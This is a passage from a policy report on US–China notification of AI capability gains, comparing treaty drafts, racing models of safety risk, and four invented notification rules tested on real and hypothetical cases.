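*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes an international network of AI safety institutes that would audit the largest models and could halt their development. Its members would have the technical skill to judge which capability gains were predictable. But the existing institutes mostly answer to governments, and none of the seven the paper lists is in China. The paper also describes the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which changing a prompt's wording can significantly affect a result.

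Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. They assume little trust between the parties, so their draft supports separate verification by the United States and China alongside a shared technical body. If both governments insisted on checking the other's compliance themselves, they would probably also want to decide for themselves what had been foreseeable.

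Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was building a prohibited model. This would protect the laboratory's secrets better than a visit from a human inspector. To judge whether a capability gain was unexpected, the AI inspector would also need a forecast made before the gain. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the inspector.

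### Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

All four arguments depend on the assumption that telling a rival about a gain does more good than harm. In a simple model by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing this information can make a disaster more likely. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

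A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. In each situation they look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

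| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but a notification duty could not restore it, because laboratories test their own models. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where making capabilities public raises the risk in two of the four rows and lowers it in one.

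The results differ because the winner takes risks for different reasons. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to 1, where e is the enmity between the teams, so weaker teams take more risk. When capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by Δ instead chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 accepts a 20% chance of disaster, but one that is ahead by only 0.2 accepts 80%. Public information therefore makes even a very capable leader reckless if it has a close rival.

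Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one strong assumption of this model, that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, two states choose how much safety to give up, and luck also affects the result. If kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ is a state's performance, its probability of winning is

P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is very high, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

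When the model includes luck, public information is often safer than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, public information is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6. At lower values, a leader has less to gain by neglecting safety, even if it knows that a rival is close behind.

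The case for notices therefore depends on whether the AI race is decisive. Followers have repeatedly come within months of the leading models, and no laboratory has turned a small lead into a permanent one, which suggests that the race is not very decisive. But the first laboratory to automate its own research might gain a lead that nobody could close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect states to believe that a race is decisive when they are confident about the pace of research, as American and British officials were about the atomic bomb by 1942. The steady rise of AI benchmark scores could encourage similar confidence.

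In the models, when capabilities are public, the risk is highest if the competitors are about equal. A notice that a rival has caught up may therefore prompt the leader to cut back on safety. News that the leader has pulled further ahead should have the opposite effect, because a leader with a large and well-known lead can be careful without losing it. If racing is the main worry, this favours notices about the frontier over notices about rivals.

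Fearon's model supports the opposite conclusion, because a sudden advance by the leader could be the kind of shift in power that makes an attack worthwhile for the state left behind. The racing models exclude this possibility because their states cannot attack each other and can compete only by giving up safety. A drafter has to judge whether a state that learns it is far behind will relax or consider sabotage. That probably depends on whether the state expects the leader to use the advantage against it.

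A duty to report gains would also leave some dangerous errors uncorrected. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by announcing that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States had expected too much of its rival, so the Soviets had no unexpected gain to report. Only a duty to correct exaggerated fears would have helped, but Khrushchev benefited from those fears and so had reason not to correct them.

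In both racing models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so no one can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, and each can threaten to race if the other breaks the agreement.

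Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, L, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that cheats at top speed can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the cheater gains a lead of three months of work at top speed. At low risk, the agreement fails however short the lag, because both firms prefer to race. At intermediate risk, it holds only if the lag is short enough, and at high risk it can hold even if the lag is long.

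Information helps in this model because the other firm can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. To shorten the lag, they suggest placing an outside evaluator in a laboratory. One such evaluator is METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do. This would matter most for models that a laboratory is still keeping to itself. Moonshot announced K3 publicly, so a same-day notice would have given American officials little information beyond what was in the news.

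Earlier notice would not end the race by itself. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, presents a related model in which firms push the technology to a definite level of danger before they stop, even when they see each other's progress perfectly. They go further when they learn of that progress more slowly.

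## Possible rules tested on the same cases

No one can tell which events a baseline would cover until it is written as a clause in an agreement. The four rules below are such clauses, written for this report with invented margins and deadlines.

- Rule A: A state must notify the other parties within 72 hours of a test showing that a model on its territory is at least six months ahead of the public frontier in a listed dangerous domain. The list is cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research.
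- Rule B: Each state declares in advance how capable it believes the other's best model is. A state must give notice within 72 hours of a test showing that one of its models exceeds the other's declared estimate.
- Rule C: Nobody has to give notice unprompted, but any party may request an explanation of an AI development and must receive an answer within 48 hours.
- Rule D: Rules A and C both apply.

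Under rule A, the public frontier is the level that the trend in released models predicts for the test date. Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead in cyber the same way.

### Published proposals that come close

Several proposals resemble rule A but use fixed levels. The staged plan attached to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have the United States and China notify each other before major training runs and deployments that exceed agreed thresholds. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, calls for early-warning capability thresholds, above which developers would face stricter checks. Within one country, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a trigger whenever a model shows a listed capability. A fixed level is easier to apply than a moving one, but every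 leading model eventually passes it through ordinary progress, and notices then become routine.

A moving baseline has a precedent in banking, where banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose the same method for lasting harms from AI, such as psychological damage to chatbot users. They point out that it works only after institutions have agreed on categories and report them consistently. AI developers have not yet done this for dangerous capabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

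Rule C more closely matches Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires a state that receives a concern to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. They shortened the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly. Article XI covers doubts about compliance with the draft treaty, whereas rule C would let a state ask about a legal model that worried it.

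No published proposal appears to use a rival's declared estimate as a trigger, as rule B does.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would probably object to all four rules. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices without bargaining, and they would postpone red lines until the two countries have rebuilt some trust. But they do suggest that the two sides commit to contacting each other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development". This commitment has the same gap as the incident channel unless the two sides agree on whose expectations make a development extraordinary.

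### Six cases

Three of the cases are Mythos Preview, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The other three are invented:

- An American company has a model eight months ahead of the public frontier in cyber, and uses it only internally.
- A laboratory in a third country reaches the level that the leaders passed a year ago, and keeps its weights private.
- A Chinese laboratory matches an older American model's hacking ability, as its rivals expected, but at a tenth of the training cost.

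Rule B also needs some declared estimates. We assume that China expected American models to stay on the public trend in cyber, and that the United States put Chinese models 12 months behind in January 2025 and, following CAISI, eight months behind in July 2026. We also assume that both countries put the third country two years behind, because Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need about that long to catch up if the United States and China stopped.

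The table shows who would have to speak under each rule. Rules A and B allow 72 hours from the test, and rule C allows 48 hours from the request.

| Case | Purpose a notice would serve | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Danger | US, perhaps from late February | US, perhaps from late February | US, if asked once news of the model is out | Notice, then answers |
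| DeepSeek R1 | Misreading | Nobody | China, before release | China, if asked after 20 January | Answers only |
| Kimi K3 | Both | Nobody | China, before release | China, if asked after 16 July | Answers only |
| Secret American model | Both | US, after the test | US, after the test | Nobody, unless China suspects something | Notice, then answers |
| Third country a year behind | Misreading | Nobody | The third country, if it is a party | The third country, if it is a party | Answers only |
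| Known capability at a tenth of the cost | Both | Nobody | Nobody | China, if asked after release | Answers only |

The second column is a judgement. K3 counts as a danger because anyone could soon download it, although it was well behind the leaders in cyber. The third country's model does not count as one, because defenders have had a year to prepare for its level of capability and outsiders cannot get the weights. The cheap model counts because many more groups could afford to build one like it.

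The two purposes need different timing. A warning of danger should arrive before the receiving state can read about the model in the news, since the point is to gain time. An answer meant to prevent misreading can often come a few days later. If American officials had requested an explanation on the day Moonshot announced K3, they would have had a reply by 18 July, four days before the White House accused the company of covert distillation.

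By these standards, four cases warranted a warning of danger and five warranted a message to prevent misreading. In the count below, a notice is needless if it did not serve the purpose in question, except that an answer to a request is never needless, because somebody wanted it.

| Rule | Danger: missed | Danger: needless | Misreading: missed | Misreading: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
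| B | 1 of 4 | 2 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 1 |

Rule A works fairly well for warnings but poorly for correcting misreading, and the opposite is true of rule C. Rule D fails only in not flagging K3 and the cheap model as dangers. A second baseline for public weights might have caught K3 if the margin were small enough.

These totals could easily change. The secret model counts as a success for rules A, B and D only if the American government knows about it; otherwise, each of those rules misses one more case under both purposes. The totals also depend on the margin in rule A. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead in cyber, so a nine-month margin would have excluded it, while a two-month margin would probably have included GPT-5.5 as well. All six cases were picked for being alarming, so they cannot show how many needless notices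 a rule would produce in an ordinary year.

The notice about Mythos Preview may also have been needed to prevent misreading. MacCarthy and Schonander report that no Chinese institution was in Project Glasswing and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. An official in Beijing could have wondered whether the Americans meant to use the model as a weapon.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the third country. Even if it joined, a notice triggered by test results might come too late. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a state outside a treaty that starts far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the leaders' scale and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave the treaty at four months'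 notice. Those months would be over before such a state had a model to test, so the leaders would learn more by watching chip sales and building sites.

Only a request can produce an explanation for the cheap model, and whether an explanation is needed depends on how fast costs normally fall. If the computing needed to reach a given level falls 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving is normal after about seven months. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the same saving takes 20 months. A government that assumed the slower rate might wrongly suspect hidden spending.

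### Misuse of declared estimates

Rule B does well in the count partly because the declarations were assumed to be sincere. Epoch AI's measurements of China's lag between 2023 and 2025 ranged from 4 to 14 months. If the United States had declared a lag of 15 months throughout, every Chinese model that set one of those measurements would have arrived sooner than estimated, and China would have owed a notice for each. If the United States had declared 3 months, China would have owed no notices.

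A government that wants disclosures has a reason to declare that its rival is far behind. A government that fears looking surprised has a reason to declare that its rival is close, because it would then avoid receiving an embarrassing notice, but it would also give up information it might have needed. American officials already choose their words with other audiences in mind. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that Washington wanted transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". That ranking suits almost any audience, but rule B would require officials to put a number on how far behind the rival is.

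An accurate declaration can reveal a leak. Suppose American agencies had secretly obtained K3's test results in June 2026, when official public estimates still put the gap at eight months. If they had updated the declaration to five months, Beijing would have learned that somebody was leaking. A declaration that overstates a rival's capability can also help that rival. Khrushchev would have welcomed an official American figure confirming that his boasts about missiles had worked.

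One remedy is to declare a range, which reveals less than a single figure. A state could make its range so wide that nothing ever fell outside it, so the parties would need to penalise width as well as error. Statisticians have a standard way to do this. If a forecaster gives a range from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome from the range)

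The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and a lower score is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and each month outside the range adds 10 points. If the true gap turns out to be five months, a declaration of 3 to 6 months scores 3, one of 0 to 24 months scores 24, and one of 15 to 18 months scores 103. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by declaring the range it believes in.

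But scores could only embarrass a government that always declared absurd figures, and it might accept a terrible score in exchange for a year of Chinese disclosures. The parties would also have to agree on the true gap, and K3's lag was four to five months on one index but less than two months on another.

Symmetrical declarations might restrain both sides, since a state that used an absurd figure to demand notices could expect the same treatment. The symmetry would be imperfect because the United States mostly has to estimate a gap, while China has to estimate how far American companies will push the frontier. They also start with different evidence. The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks from their products. But anyone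 can download most leading Chinese models.

Each state could instead file its estimate confidentially with a neutral body. The other state would submit its test results to that body and learn only whether they exceeded the estimate. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers some precedent, since it receives intelligence from its members and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks, as Scher and colleagues note.

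Yet even yes-or-no answers would reveal information about a sealed estimate. If the estimate is a whole number of months from 1 to 16, a state that could submit any result it liked would find it with four well-chosen submissions, because each answer halves the possibilities. The body would therefore have to accept only results from genuine models and check them, which means holding both countries' most sensitive test results as well as their estimates. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could not do this as drafted, because it must pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering, and each would receive the other's sealed estimate.

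### What makes a request for explanation work

Rule C avoids these problems because a worried state only has to ask. But the answer may contain very little, as Ukraine's requests to Russia under the Vienna Document show. Even an honest government could answer poorly if it did not know what its own companies were doing.

The two governments have some of the access they would need. CAISI has agreements to test models from the major American laboratories before release, and China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees security assessments of Chinese models, according to Logogram. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and describes a similar problem in China. A request could therefore spend most of its 48 hours moving between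 offices.

Routine reporting by companies would help if it were fast enough. When the US Commerce Department planned to collect quarterly reports from AI developers, IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that this schedule might miss rapid breakthroughs. It recommended letting officials demand extra reports and giving employees and outside evaluators a voluntary way to report. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls for domestic registration of models and training runs above certain levels of computing or capability, so that governments can see the most advanced AI within their borders. With such a register, an official could at least find the right company within an hour or two.

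Even then, 48 hours is a short time to investigate a technical question. The two deadlines in Article XI seem more realistic, with a quick acknowledgement that somebody is looking into it and a substantive reply within five days.

The reply also needs to contain something the other side can check. If Beijing had answered a request about K3 by giving the model's scores on hacking tests, American testers could have rerun the tests, but they would have needed Moonshot's records to check a claim that the company never trained on Claude's output. IDAIS calls for research into ways for states to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. Scher and colleagues go further and provide for inspections, which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection requires the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China,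 so either could veto one of its own laboratory.

Finally, a state's refusal to answer must have consequences for it. One is suspicion, which rises more when innocent states usually answer. Suppose a worried state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and that a rival with one would refuse to answer 60% of the time. A refusal raises the estimate to 72% if innocent states refuse only 10% of the time, but to only 34% if they refuse half the time.

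The best way to discourage silence may be to make answering less risky. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar sentence in a US–China agreement would let an official explain a surprising model without conceding that anything was wrong with it. The parties could add a modest penalty, such as suspending a state's right to make requests until it answers the ones it has received. Under the draft treaty, the council can call for heavier penalties, including sanctions, but only after it has found a violation, and a legal model would not violate the treaty just because it was surprising.

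### Accessible and undisclosed models

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much a worried state can find out without an official reply. UK AISI and CAISI measured the model's hacking ability within a week of its announcement, and to do so they needed access to the model but not an explanation from Beijing. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

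No test of K3 could show whether Moonshot had a stronger model in reserve. This test was also not designed to show whether the company had used Claude's answers or banned chips, the subjects of Washington's accusations that week. Rule C would therefore have been most useful for questions about K3's origins, where a reply would have been hardest to check.

Chinese officials had far less evidence about Mythos Preview. They could read what Anthropic and AISI published but could not repeat the tests. In June the US government briefly restricted foreign access even to Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version. MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that the more capable Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users.

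A model that a company never announces leaves only indirect traces. Scher and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, and the site's power lines and waste heat are visible from satellites. These signs show how much computing power a company has, but not what its models can do, much as uranium was a poor guide to the Soviet bomb. The most direct evidence would probably come from an employee. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see rewards for informants as paying citizens to betray their countries.
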